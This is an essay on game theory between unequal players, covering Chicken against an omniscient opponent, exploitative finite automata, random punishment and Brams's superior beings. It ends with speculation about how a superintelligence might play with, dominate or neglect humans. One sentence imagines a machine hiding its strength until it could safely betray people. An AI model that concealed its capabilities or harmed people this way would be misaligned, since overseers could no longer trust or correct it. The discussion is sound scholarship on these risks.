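| Stronger player swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Stronger player drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A crash is the worst outcome for both, so each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If neither knows what the other will do and each tosses a coin, both average 2.5.

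Suppose the stronger player can foresee the weaker one's choice, and the weaker one knows this. If the weaker player drives straight, the stronger player will swerve, because 2 is better than 1. If the weaker player swerves, the stronger player will drive straight. The weaker player therefore gets 4 by driving straight or 2 by swerving, so it drives straight. The stronger player gets only 2, its security level, which it could have guaranteed by swerving without any foresight.

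Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of his book on superior beings. There are 78 different games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Brams found that in six of them, including Chicken, the weaker player can get its best outcome this way, at the omniscient player's expense. In two more, it can get its second-best outcome, although both players would prefer another outcome that the omniscient player's foresight prevents them from reaching.

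The foresight doesn't have to be perfect. If the stronger player predicts correctly with probability r and acts on its prediction, the weaker player averages 4r + (1 − r) by driving straight and 2r + 3(1 − r) by swerving, so driving straight is better whenever r is above one half. To take advantage of the foresight, though, the weaker player has to know about it. If it didn't and tossed a coin, a stronger player with perfect foresight would get 4 half the time and 2 the other half. That average of 3 is more than the 2 it gets when the weaker player always drives straight, so the stronger player has a reason to hide how well it can predict.

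In Brams's own solution, either player may change its move after their first choices, then the other may respond, and so on. Suppose both begin by swerving, for a payoff of 3 each. If the stronger player then switched to driving straight, the weaker player would do the same, bringing both down to 1. The stronger player would then do best to swerve, which would leave it with 2. Because the stronger player foresees this, it keeps swerving, and both stay at 3.

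The weaker player can't gain by driving straight from the start either. The stronger player could swerve at first and then switch to driving straight. The weaker player would then rather swerve for a payoff of 2 than keep driving straight for a payoff of 1.

Both lines of reasoning depend on a threat to accept the crash payoff for a while and then leave it. That is possible in a price war or a blockade, but not in a collision. Brams notes in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* (2001) that many analysts have treated the crisis as a game of Chicken, though he has argued that another game fits it better. Whichever game fits, the crisis lasted long enough for both governments to change course.

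Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, disagrees with Brams and argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, those described by a single table of payoffs. Letting the players keep moving turns Chicken into a different game, so this helps a stronger player only if it really has those further moves. Brams also identifies six games with a second paradox, in which further moves may not help. Jordan adds that omniscience is sometimes useful, because players who each try to do what is best for the others can all end up worse off, and an omniscient player would not make that mistake.

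The weaker driver wins because its opponent is sure it won't swerve. Athenarium's *The Game of Chicken*, which draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, describes the general method as leaving the other driver the last clear chance to avoid the crash. The commitment has to be convincing, which may be easier for a simple player than a sophisticated one. A sophisticated driver might reconsider and swerve at the last moment, which a car that can only go straight cannot do. Heller and Winter's *Rule Rationality* (2013) studies a milder version of this advantage, which players can gain by following rules of thumb across different games when their opponents may notice.

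### A machine that benefits from being understood

In a repeated game, the stronger player can learn its opponent's habits, so it doesn't need foresight. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, examined what happens when the weaker player is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. Its current state determines its next move, and the opponent's move determines its next state. Tit for tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

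Gilboa and Samet assumed that the machine is connected, meaning the stronger player can bring it from any state to any other by some series of moves. They showed that the stronger player then has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every such machine. It can experiment until it knows how the machine works, then play the best reply forever. It may do badly in many rounds while experimenting, but a finite number of bad rounds doesn't change its average payoff over an endless game.

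Having a dominant strategy can hurt the stronger player by making it predictable. The weaker player knows that its opponent will adapt to whatever machine it chooses, so it can choose one that exploits this. Gilboa and Samet, whose paper is subtitled "The Tyranny of the Weak", compare this to blackmail.

The four-state machine in the table would work in the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. It starts in state 3.

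| State | Machine's move | Next state if the stronger player cooperates | Next state if the stronger player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Defects | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Defects | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Cooperates | 3 | 1 |

If the stronger player always cooperates, the machine alternates between states 3 and 4. The stronger player gets 0 and 3 in turn, an average of 1.5, while the weaker player gets 5 and 3, an average of 4. If the stronger player defects whenever the machine cooperates, it gets 5, but it must then cooperate for three rounds, getting 0 in each, before the machine cooperates again. That plan averages 1.25, and constant defection averages 1. A stronger player that has learned how the machine works therefore cooperates in every round, even though the machine defects in half of them.

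With more states, the weaker player could bring its own average close to 4.33 and leave the stronger player barely above 1. Press and Dyson's extorter similarly takes most of the gains by keeping to a fixed rule while its opponent adapts. The method favours the player known to be inflexible, even if that player is less capable.

This exploitation also requires the stronger player to be patient. If its discount factor is below about 0.84, it does better to defect the first time the four-state machine cooperates than to keep accepting the machine's terms.

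### Why the machine has to forgive

The four-state machine is connected because three rounds of cooperation always bring it back to state 4. Grim trigger is not connected, because once it starts to defect, nothing the opponent does can make it cooperate again.

Suppose the stronger player faces either grim trigger or a machine that always cooperates. Both machines cooperate as long as the stronger player does, so it can tell them apart only by defecting. If the machine always cooperates, the stronger player does best by defecting forever, which averages 5. But a single defection against grim trigger reduces its average from 3 to 1 for the rest of the game, so there it does best never to defect. The stronger player therefore no longer has a dominant strategy. If it thinks the chance of grim trigger is g, testing the machine gives it a long-run average of 5 − 4g, which is better than 3 only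 when g is below one half.

In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang call strategies like grim trigger "vengeful". Fortnow and Whang give the stronger player a grace period for learning, and compare its results only with those of strategies that made the same moves during that period. By this standard, one strategy eventually does as well as possible against any finite automaton. But the standard is low, because a player can meet it by defecting against grim trigger during the grace period and then defecting forever, even though it then gets 1 a round and could have had 3 by cooperating from the start.

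Learning can also take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that defects until its opponent has played a secret sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. The machine needs only 21 states for a sequence of 20 moves, but whatever method the stronger player uses, some sequence will take it more than a million rounds to find. With 40 moves, it can take more than a trillion rounds, or about 35,000 years at one round a second.

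A secret like this doesn't help a blackmailer, whose terms have to be easy to discover. Being simple helps the weaker player only if the stronger player can see how simple it is, so the weaker player might do best to publish its machine's rules.

Gilboa and Samet's reasoning no longer applies when the weaker player has a real computer, because the stronger player can't simply learn its strategy and make the best reply. Fortnow and Whang constructed a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma that an ordinary computer could carry out in a reasonable time. In their version of the game, where defecting against a cooperator pays 4, no program can average more than 2.5 against this strategy, although a player not limited to what programs can do would average 4.

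### Games of pure conflict

A machine can blackmail its opponent only if it has something to give or withhold, which it lacks in a game of pure conflict, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Gilboa and Samet proved that in such games the stronger player can hold any finite automaton's long-run average payoff down to its security level, even if the automaton is not connected.

Suppose again that the weaker player hides a jewel in one of two boxes. If that player is a machine with fixed rules and no randomness, a stronger player that has learned the rules can predict every move and find the jewel every time. Early mistakes don't matter, because the machine is equally predictable in whatever state they leave it. Learning is also much faster than in the prisoner's dilemma. For matching pennies, which has the same structure as the jewel game, Fortnow and Whang found a method whose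 learning time grows only as a fixed power of the number of states.

The weaker player can defend itself by choosing its machine at random. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1993) found that this defense works even if the stronger player's machine is polynomially larger. If the weaker player's machine has n states and the stronger player's has n² or n¹⁰, then as n grows the result still approaches that of a single round between players who choose at random. The weaker player would keep the jewel about half the time.

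To see why, suppose the weaker player tosses a coin 1,000 times and builds a 1,000-state machine that repeats the list of results forever. The stronger player has a machine with a million states. Each time the list restarts, the stronger player's machine is in one of those million states, so it has at most a million ways to play the next 1,000 rounds. Each way amounts to guessing coin tosses. The chance that any of them finds the jewel in at least 60% of the rounds is less than one in 400.

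A vastly larger machine can do better. Ben-Porath's 1991 working paper of the same title describes one that first identifies its opponent and then switches to a part designed to beat it. In the jewel game, his construction needs 128 states to beat every machine with two states, 17,496 for three states, and about 10²⁴ for ten. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* shows that if the weaker player has n states and n is large, somewhat more than 2ⁿ states are enough to leave that player with almost nothing.

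These figures make the weaker player look safer than it is, because a small amount of memory can produce a huge number of states. A machine that can record any list of 1,000 coin tosses needs at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, but an ordinary computer can store the list in 125 bytes. A stronger player with that much memory could write down the list the first time through and find the jewel every time after that. The weaker player should toss a new coin in every round, which makes it safe with only one state.

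### Too simple to count

In a prisoner's dilemma of known length, the weaker player's limits can help both players, because a player that can't count the rounds can't act on backward induction.

Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the weaker player, limited to a machine with at most seven states, plays grim trigger, which needs only two. The stronger player scores highest by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, which gives it 32 points and the weaker player 27. GPT-5 and its partners happened to get these same scores in Pal and colleagues' games.

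The weaker player would like to defect in round nine, before its opponent does. But a machine needs nine states to cooperate for eight rounds and then defect. With seven states, it can delay its first defection until round seven at the latest. If it gets through seven rounds without defecting, it has started to repeat itself and will cooperate for as long as its opponent does. Defecting in round seven would bring it 26 points if the stronger player then defected for the rest of the game, which is less than the 27 it gets by cooperating. It therefore keeps cooperating, and since the stronger player has no early defection to fear, cooperation does not unravel.

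Neyman proved in 1985 that nearly full cooperation can be an equilibrium in long games of known length, even when both machines have far more states than there are rounds, up to any fixed power of the number of rounds. Machines of that size have enough states to count to the last round, unless they need those states for something else, such as following any of the many patterns that the players choose between at random.

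The result fails if both machines grow exponentially with the length of the game, because each can then carry out any plan at all. For ten rounds, 1,023 states are enough. But Neyman's more general theorem limits only the smaller machine, so the weaker player's limits can be enough to make cooperation possible, however large the stronger player's machine is.

This gives the stronger player a reason to prefer a partner that can't count, and perhaps to prevent it from learning to. The weaker player may not get a good deal, though. Neyman's theorem allows very unequal divisions, as the folk theorem does for endless games, and in the ten-round example the stronger player still betrays its partner at the end.

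### How a stronger player can escape

The four-state machine works because the weaker player expects its opponent to adapt. If the stronger player could first commit to playing grim trigger against every machine, the weaker player would do best to choose a machine that cooperated, and both would get 3 a round. The stronger player would have to stick to grim trigger even if the weaker player chose the four-state machine anyway. Both would then get 1 a round. Compared with the stronger player giving in, that is a loss of 0.5 a round for the stronger player and 3 for the weaker player.

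A commitment like this has no effect on a weaker player that can't understand it, or that chose its machine before the stronger player made the commitment. If both players have committed, they crash. But a stronger player that expects many opponents may accept a crash for its reputation, as the chain store may accept a price war. It loses 1 by crashing and gains 2 whenever a later opponent swerves instead of driving straight.

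The stronger player could also visibly give up its foresight. The two would then be playing ordinary Chicken, where tossing coins would bring it 2.5 on average instead of 2. The more capable it is, the harder it may be to convince anyone that it isn't using its foresight.

The more capable player can escape this disadvantage more reliably by changing the payoffs. Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* describes a race against an all-knowing alien who can still die. His foresight makes him easier to threaten. If his vehicle were so strong that a crash was worth 2.5 to him instead of 1, he would be harder to threaten, because he would drive straight whatever he foresaw. The human would then have to swerve.

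In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the stronger player might replace the machine, destroy it, or do the work itself. The weaker player then has to offer the stronger player more than it could get from any of these options. The table shows the most the weaker player could get from a machine, depending on what the stronger player can get without the machine.

| Stronger player's payoff per round without the machine | Weaker player's average is at most |
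|---|---|
| 1 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 3.67 |
| 2.5 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 1.50 |

Above 4.33, the weaker player can't match the alternative without falling below the 1 it gets from mutual defection.

Getting rid of the machine may involve a large loss, but a patient player can still gain overall. Suppose the stronger player has a discount factor of 0.99 and could find a new partner that cooperated fully. It would then get 3 a round instead of the 1.5 it gets with the four-state machine. That gain is worth 150 in total, so the player would accept a loss of up to 150 to make the change. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would accept a loss of only up to 15.

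## Arbitrary and harmful play

A weaker player can exploit a stronger one whose responses it can foresee, as the human driver does in Chicken against an all-knowing opponent. A stronger player may therefore want to be hard to predict. Its conduct will then seem capricious to weaker players, and some of it will hurt them. To them it may look the same as harm for its own sake, but a capricious player may have no wish to harm anyone. Brams makes a similar distinction in *Superior Beings*, where he writes that a superior being whose conduct seems amoral isn't necessarily vindictive and may only be making choices that look aimless.

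### Random checks

Suppose a weaker player gains 1 by breaking a rule if nobody checks, and loses 4 if the stronger player catches it. If the stronger player checks a share q of rounds at random, breaking the rule is worth an average of (1 − q) − 4q = 1 − 5q. This is zero when q is one in five, so checking slightly more often makes obeying the better choice. The same number of checks on a fixed schedule would fail, because if a check came every fifth round, the weaker player would obey in that round and break the rule in the other four.

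The random checks deter everyone, so the people who face them have done nothing wrong and see no pattern. Among a hundred people over ten rounds, about eleven would face no checks and about twelve would face four or more. Those twelve could easily conclude that the stronger player had something against them.

If the penalty for breaking a rule is harsher, the stronger player can check less often. Scientific American's *January 2006 Puzzle Solutions* (2006) gives an example in which two honest players get 3 each and a player who cheats an honest partner gets 4. If cheating has a one-in-ten chance of bringing a penalty of −9 instead, it is worth only 2.7 on average. In the rule-breaking game, if the loss were 99 instead of 4, one check in a hundred rounds would be enough. The stronger player saves effort, but someone who breaks the rule by mistake will now usually lose nothing and occasionally,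 by chance, lose 99.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) includes a chapter on randomised promises and threats. A player whose only punishment is far too severe for the offence can use chance to threaten a small risk of that punishment instead.

Random checking works best if the stronger player can commit to it. Suppose the stronger player loses 1 point for each check and 10 for each breach in a round it doesn't check. Once the checks deter everyone, it would do better by stopping them. Without a commitment, in equilibrium it checks one round in five and the weaker player breaks the rule in one round in ten. The stronger player then loses 1 point a round on average. If it could commit to checking just over a fifth of rounds, it would lose only about 0.2.

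### Punishing the innocent

The sixth chapter of *Superior Beings* gives another reason for random conduct, in Brams's Truth Game. Crisman (2016) explains in *Game Theory Meets the Bible* that the superior being in this game is not quite omniscient and detects the human's choice correctly only with some probability. In some games, it should therefore follow a mixed strategy and sometimes ignore what it thinks the human is doing, even if this makes it seem capricious.

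The rule-breaking game can show why. Suppose the stronger player watches every round but has a one-in-ten chance of misjudging whether the person broke the rule. Breaking the rule still gains the person 1, and punishment takes away 5, whether or not they are guilty. Punishing every apparent breach would deter people from breaking the rule, but it would also punish an obedient person in a tenth of rounds.

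The stronger player can do better by punishing only a random share *a* of apparent breaches. An obedient person then loses 0.5*a* per round on average, while a rule-breaker gets 1 − 4.5*a*. Obeying is at least as good as breaking the rule when *a* is one quarter or more. At one quarter, the stronger player punishes obedient people in only 2.5% of rounds and still deters breaches.

| How often the stronger player sees correctly | Share of apparent breaches it must punish | How often it punishes an obedient person |
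|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 40% |
| 75% | 40% | 10% |
| 90% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 20.4% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | Never |

Below 60%, even punishing every apparent breach would not deter anyone. Above it, everyone obeys, so the stronger player punishes only innocent people. It could infer that they are innocent, but it would have to keep punishing them, because others would start to break the rule if it stopped. As with the random checks, it needs some way to commit itself.

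Brams applies his case for arbitrary conduct to the problem of evil, the question of how a benevolent God could allow undeserved suffering. In the Book of Job, a blameless man loses his wealth, children and health, and never learns why. Job's misfortunes would fit a mixed strategy, but almost any short series of events can fit one, so this shows only that his suffering could have a rational basis.

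The story also offers another explanation for Job's suffering. Readers learn at the start that Satan has challenged God over Job's faith, and *Divine Games* (Brams, 2018) treats the episode as a game in which Job is tested. His suffering then has a definite cause, but Job cannot see it, so he cannot tell a hidden test from a random choice.

### Threats from a player that does not die

Carrying out a punishment usually also hurts the player who threatened it. *Credible Commitments* points out that a threat hurts its maker if it fails, whereas a promise does so if it succeeds. A player who expects few more rounds may prefer to let an offence go, and others will then ignore its threats. In Brams's sixth chapter, immortality helps a superior being because repeated play gives it a reason to carry out threats that would hurt it in a single game. He presents the Punishment Game as a case where immortality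 is decisive.

Suppose a weaker player with 20 rounds to live gets 2 points in a round if it obeys, 3 if it disobeys and goes unpunished, and 1 if it disobeys and the stronger player punishes it. Compared with obeying, disobeying gains 1 point in each unpunished round and loses 1 in each punished round, so it is worthwhile only if the stronger player stops punishing after fewer than ten rounds. For a player with four rounds to live, the stronger player would have to stop after fewer than two.

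Suppose obedience is worth 1 a round to the stronger player, which loses 1 in each round it punishes and gets nothing when it tolerates disobedience. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses about 9.6 in present value over ten rounds of punishment. If everyone obeys from then on, it gains about 90, but only 8.6 of this comes from the punished person's remaining ten rounds. The rest comes from people who live later, so the punishment is worthwhile only if they hear about it and believe it could happen to them.

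A person who is punished to impress onlookers will probably find the punishment excessive. In *Biblical Games* (1980), Brams attributed much of God's harmful conduct in the Hebrew Bible to an "overweening concern for His reputation". Concern for reputation is also why the chain store in Selten's game fights price wars.

Threats can be used to stop someone from doing something or to make them do it. Brams found only one two-by-two game in which a superior being could use both kinds. Strong states often try to make weaker ones act, and often fail. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, attributes these failures partly to the damage that giving in would do to the weaker state's reputation. An immortal player can always return with another demand, so a weaker player has some reason to resist the first one even when obeying it would be easy.

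### Hiding and revealing

*Superior Beings* (Vierling-Claassen, 2008), a review of Brams's book, attributes arbitrary conduct to a conflict between God's wish to remain unknowable and people's wish to understand God. Brams's *The revelation game* describes a game with this conflict. A superior being wants above all for a human to believe in it, and would also rather stay hidden. The human mainly wants evidence that settles the question either way, and would rather believe than not. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the superior being's ranking first.

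| | Human believes | Human does not believe |
|---|---|---|
| Being reveals itself | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Being stays hidden | 4, 2 | 2, 3 |

The being does better by staying hidden, whatever the human does. A human who knows this does better by not believing, so the being gets 2 and the human gets 3, although both would prefer that the being reveal itself and the human believe.

If the human doesn't know the being's preferences, the being can deceive the human. Suppose it convinces the human that it would rather reveal itself whatever happens. The human will then believe. The being can reveal itself and get 3, and the human never learns of the deception, or it can stay hidden and get 4, which exposes the deception.

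If these numbers measured amounts as well as rankings, the being would gain 1 now by staying hidden, but it would get 2 instead of 3 in every later round if humans no longer trusted it. In that case, revealing itself would be at least as good at any discount factor of one half or more. But if each human met the being only once and heard nothing from those who met it earlier, it could deceive every one of them.

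The humans could protect themselves by ignoring whatever the being told them about its wishes, because, as *Lying and deception in games* points out, deception is possible only if the listener is open to influence. In the Revelation Game, though, listeners who could not be influenced would be back at the outcome both sides want to avoid.

Brams also lets the players keep changing their moves. The being reveals itself to an unbeliever, who starts to believe. The being then hides again, and the human eventually stops believing for lack of evidence. If the being can continue this cycle longer than the human can, the human settles for belief without evidence, which is the being's favourite outcome. Brams doesn't expect this to last, because memories of the evidence fade over generations and the being has to reveal itself again. A person who lived through only part of the cycle would see evidence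 appear or disappear for no apparent reason.

### If the stronger player foresees everything

A player that knew in advance who would break a rule would not need to check people at random. It could stop only those people, as the last row of the table of punishments suggests. The magazine Open argues more broadly, in its review of *Divine Games*, that full foreknowledge on one side leaves hardly any game to analyse, and that Brams avoids this problem by assuming that his superior being's powers have limits.

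The objection holds for a player with perfect foresight, but a player can be far more capable than others without having it. Prediction may also take a lot of effort. If predicting one person's action in one round takes one unit of effort, doing so for a million people takes a million units a round. Randomly checking a fifth of them would take 200,000 units, or 10,000 if the loss for offenders is large enough that checking one person in a hundred deters them.

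A player that can't yet predict people may treat them arbitrarily in order to learn. To find out whether help makes people more cooperative, it has to help some people and refuse similar ones, and the most reliable way to choose is at random, as in a drug trial. If help raised the share who cooperate from 50% to 60%, the player would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Nothing the refused people had done would explain why they were refused. Such treatment should become less common once the player has its answer, unless people change and it has to test them again.

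Unpredictable rewards can be useful even to a player with perfect foresight, because the benefit comes from the weaker player's uncertainty. A weaker player who is rewarded every round notices at once when the rewards stop. But if rewards come at random in a tenth of rounds, there is a 12% chance that any given 20 rounds will contain none, so the weaker player can't soon be sure that anything has changed. Psychologists have found that animals and people trained with occasional rewards often keep responding longer after the rewards stop than those rewarded every time. A stronger player could use this to get more work for fewer rewards.

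Conduct can also look random when it isn't. A player might use a secret formula to choose whom to check, and without the key nobody could tell the results from coin tosses. Or it might act to produce effects so distant that the people involved never see them. One person could learn very little from their own experience about which of these was happening. People who pooled their records could learn more, because checks that fell mostly on one group would be hard to explain by chance.

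### Whether conduct can show superiority

Brams argues that people may be unable to tell from a being's conduct whether it is superior. He considers three powers it might have in a game: continuing to change its move after the other player has to stop, waiting until the other has chosen, and making threats that hold over repeated play. None of these powers helps in 31 of the 57 simple two-by-two games in which the players disagree about the best outcome. At least one helps in the other 26.

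In one game that Crisman reproduces, a superior being chooses whether to be knowable, and a human chooses whether to investigate. The being prefers to be unknowable whatever the human does, and if it is unknowable, the human does better not to investigate. The being gets its favourite outcome, but an ordinary player with the same preferences would too, so the result is not evidence of special power.

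Watching more games would usually settle the question. If someone watched a being play five games drawn at random from the 57, there would be about a 5% chance that its powers made no difference in any of them. But a being that chose its own games could avoid the revealing ones indefinitely, and a machine hiding its strength until it could safely betray people would have reason to do so.

Counting types of game also gives little indication of how often real situations resemble each one. Brams stresses that his book isn't a work of science and that nobody could test its claims about God. Crisman objects that Brams leaves out benevolence, rectitude and love, so an analysis based on power and knowledge may be incomplete. The omission is serious for a weaker player, because what the stronger player wants determines whether its unpredictable conduct is an inconvenience or a disaster.

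### When spite pays

Spite means accepting a lower payoff to reduce someone else's. Suppose the stronger player's satisfaction is its own payoff minus a share w of the weaker player's. It will then give up c to cause a loss of h whenever w × h is greater than c. If w is a tenth, it will give up 1 to make the weaker player lose more than 10.

Spite also makes cooperation harder to sustain. In the original prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is now worth 3 − 3w to the stronger player and mutual defection is worth 1 − w, while defecting against a cooperator is still worth 5. If the weaker player uses grim trigger, cooperation is worthwhile only when

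δ ≥ (2 + 3w)/(4 + w).

The threshold is 0.5 without spite and 0.78 when w is 0.5. When w is 1, the stronger player cares only about its lead. Its lead is zero under both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the punishment in grim trigger leaves it no worse off, and no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation.

A player with no taste for cruelty may still harm others if rewards depend on relative standing. If two firms compete for a market that only one can hold, each may benefit from taking a loss of 1 to make the other lose 3. The economist Martin Shubik studied such contests in *Games of status* (1971), which Brams cites. The motive is weaker with many rivals. If a hundred players compete for one place and one of them takes a loss to damage another, the remaining 98 benefit without losing anything.

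A far stronger player that cares about its rank has little reason to hurt players far below it, because it is already ahead of them and pushing the lowest player lower doesn't change the ranking. It might want to hold back a weaker player that was catching up or working for a rival, but that harm would serve a purpose. It would hurt players who pose no threat out of spite only if it cared about the size of its lead or valued their suffering for its own sake.

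Players can also keep harming one another even when none of them wants to. In the example behind *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, a hundred prisoners each set a dial, and the average setting determines the temperature of their prison. Everyone chooses 99 degrees, and if anyone chooses less, the others punish that prisoner by turning their own dials up to 100. A prisoner who held out at 30 would face 99.3 degrees in later rounds instead of 99, so a patient prisoner complies. The folk theorem allows this equilibrium, in which everyone is only slightly better off than at their security level.

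Such an equilibrium poorly predicts what real players would do. In discussing the example, one reader points out that two prisoners who rebelled together could get a lower temperature even while the others punished them. If the two set their dials to 30 and the other 98 prisoners set theirs to 100, the temperature would be 98.6. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* also accepts that such an equilibrium only sometimes predicts behavior. A far stronger player would have even less reason to stay in one, since nobody could punish it for leaving. Weaker players might be in more danger among several strong players who could punish each other.

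### Four kinds of play between unequal minds

A stronger player might also want weaker ones for amusement or practice. In *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* (2016), Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues asked what games a superintelligence would choose to play with people. They reasoned from cases where people are the stronger side and sorted the games by the relationship between the players.

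In friendly games, both sides enjoy themselves and the weaker one usually takes part by choice. In learning games, the stronger side teaches a skill or a way of behaving. In observational games, one side only watches, though it may have set up the conditions. In domination games, the weaker side doesn't enjoy itself, may have no choice about taking part, and may suffer or even die.

| Kind of play | Adult and child | Expert and novice | Human and animal |
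|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Peek-a-boo, tea parties | Golf with a handicap | Dog toys, polo |
| Learning | Tic-tac-toe | Coaching | Dog tricks |
| Observational | Watching a playground | Watching professional sport | Birdwatching, fish tanks |
| Domination | Forcing a child to practise | Killing beginners' characters in online games | Bullfighting, hunting for sport |

Isaksen and colleagues then consider humans as the weaker players. A friendly superintelligence might stage treasure hunts across the world, or car chases in which it took over the steering before anyone got hurt. It might compete against other machines with a few humans on its team as a handicap. As a teacher, it could keep each quantum mechanics lesson just short of the point where a student became frustrated. As an observer, it might build historical settings for people to live in, much as people furnish a fish tank.

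Even well-meant games could go wrong. A machine that understood people's psychology might design games to make them live more healthily, and people might eventually be unable to tell their own values from the ones it wanted them to have. Tickling a child starts as fun but can become distressing without the adult noticing. A superintelligence could misjudge people in the same way.

In the worst cases, machines might bet on contests between people, breed them for shows, or hunt them. They might also treat people as researchers treat the bacteria in "biotic games", where living cells serve as pieces. The researchers who defend these games argue that bacteria are countless and lack self-awareness. A machine with far richer senses might view humans similarly.

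### Why a superintelligence might play with people

Isaksen and colleagues give several reasons why a superintelligence might play. It might have been designed to want to play, or it might have developed from a program made for playing games. If it began as a computer copy of a human brain, it might keep the human play instinct.

The agent might also play to learn. Young animals practise fighting safely through play, and Jürgen Schmidhuber argues in his theory of curiosity that any system trying to learn as fast as possible will look for tasks it has only partly mastered. People would be worth studying because they made the machines and would be the most advanced general intelligences apart from them. Their behaviour might also remain hard to predict in detail, just as the behaviour of much simpler animals is hard for us to predict.

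Curiosity would give the machine a reason to keep people alive, but not to treat them well. The machine might expose some of them to hunger or fear to see how they reacted. Its curiosity may also not last. Isaksen and colleagues cite the game designer Raph Koster's view that a game is fun only while the player is learning from it. A machine that came to understand people thoroughly would lose this reason to play with them, and might then neglect them. It could also study simulated people instead of real ones.

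An agent might dominate weaker players because it imitates humans. A machine copied from a human brain could inherit a disposition to dominate weaker creatures. Language models resemble people because they learn from human writing, which contains cruelty as well as sympathy and disapproval of cruelty. Their behavior depends on which of these tendencies survive further training. Isaksen and colleagues warn that giving machines existing human ethics would not be enough, because people who hold those ethics still hunt for sport and torment beginners in online games.

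Training could also reward winning. Isaksen and colleagues imagine a machine whose original goal was to win as many games as possible, and which forces every living human to play against it constantly. It would not be trying to hurt anyone, but it would have no reason to care whether they suffered. But humans are slow opponents, and if wins over simple programs counted, the machine could collect thousands in the time one person took to make a move. Its goal would endanger people only if it had to beat humans in particular, which could happen if its training had rewarded it for outscoring human players.

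Acting on any of these motives would be wasteful. Thompson's machine, like any machine that only wants resources, has no reason to be cruel unless cruelty increases what it takes. Tormenting people uses energy and attention and ruins whatever they might have produced. But this loss would be trivial for a machine that controlled a whole solar system. Christiano argued that a trace of concern for weaker agents could be enough to save them. If so, a trace of pleasure in their suffering could also be enough to harm them.

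Harm for its own sake still seems much less likely than harm through use or neglect. Soares's objection to Christiano applies here too, because a wish to make people suffer is as specific a goal as respect for their preferences. A machine could take the land people live on without any special goal concerning them. A wish to hurt them would need a source, such as imitation of human cruelty or competitive training that rewarded the machine for people's losses, and designers can look for both.

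The analogies are only limited evidence of how likely any of this is. Isaksen and colleagues found examples for every combination in their table, so a gap in ability doesn't determine what kind of play follows. Humans are the stronger side in all the examples. Adults usually love the children they play with, experts were once novices, and people evolved from animals that played, but a machine might share none of this history.

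The comparison with animals involves the widest gap in capability, and it supports the claim that intelligence does not guarantee kindness. It also suggests that sport is a minor part of the danger, since people kill far more animals for food than for amusement. Most countries have banned dog fights and cockfights because people who objected to the cruelty had enough power to stop it. The animals could not have forced these bans themselves. A superintelligence that enjoyed such games with humans would be restrained in this way only if other agents objected and were strong enough to stop it.
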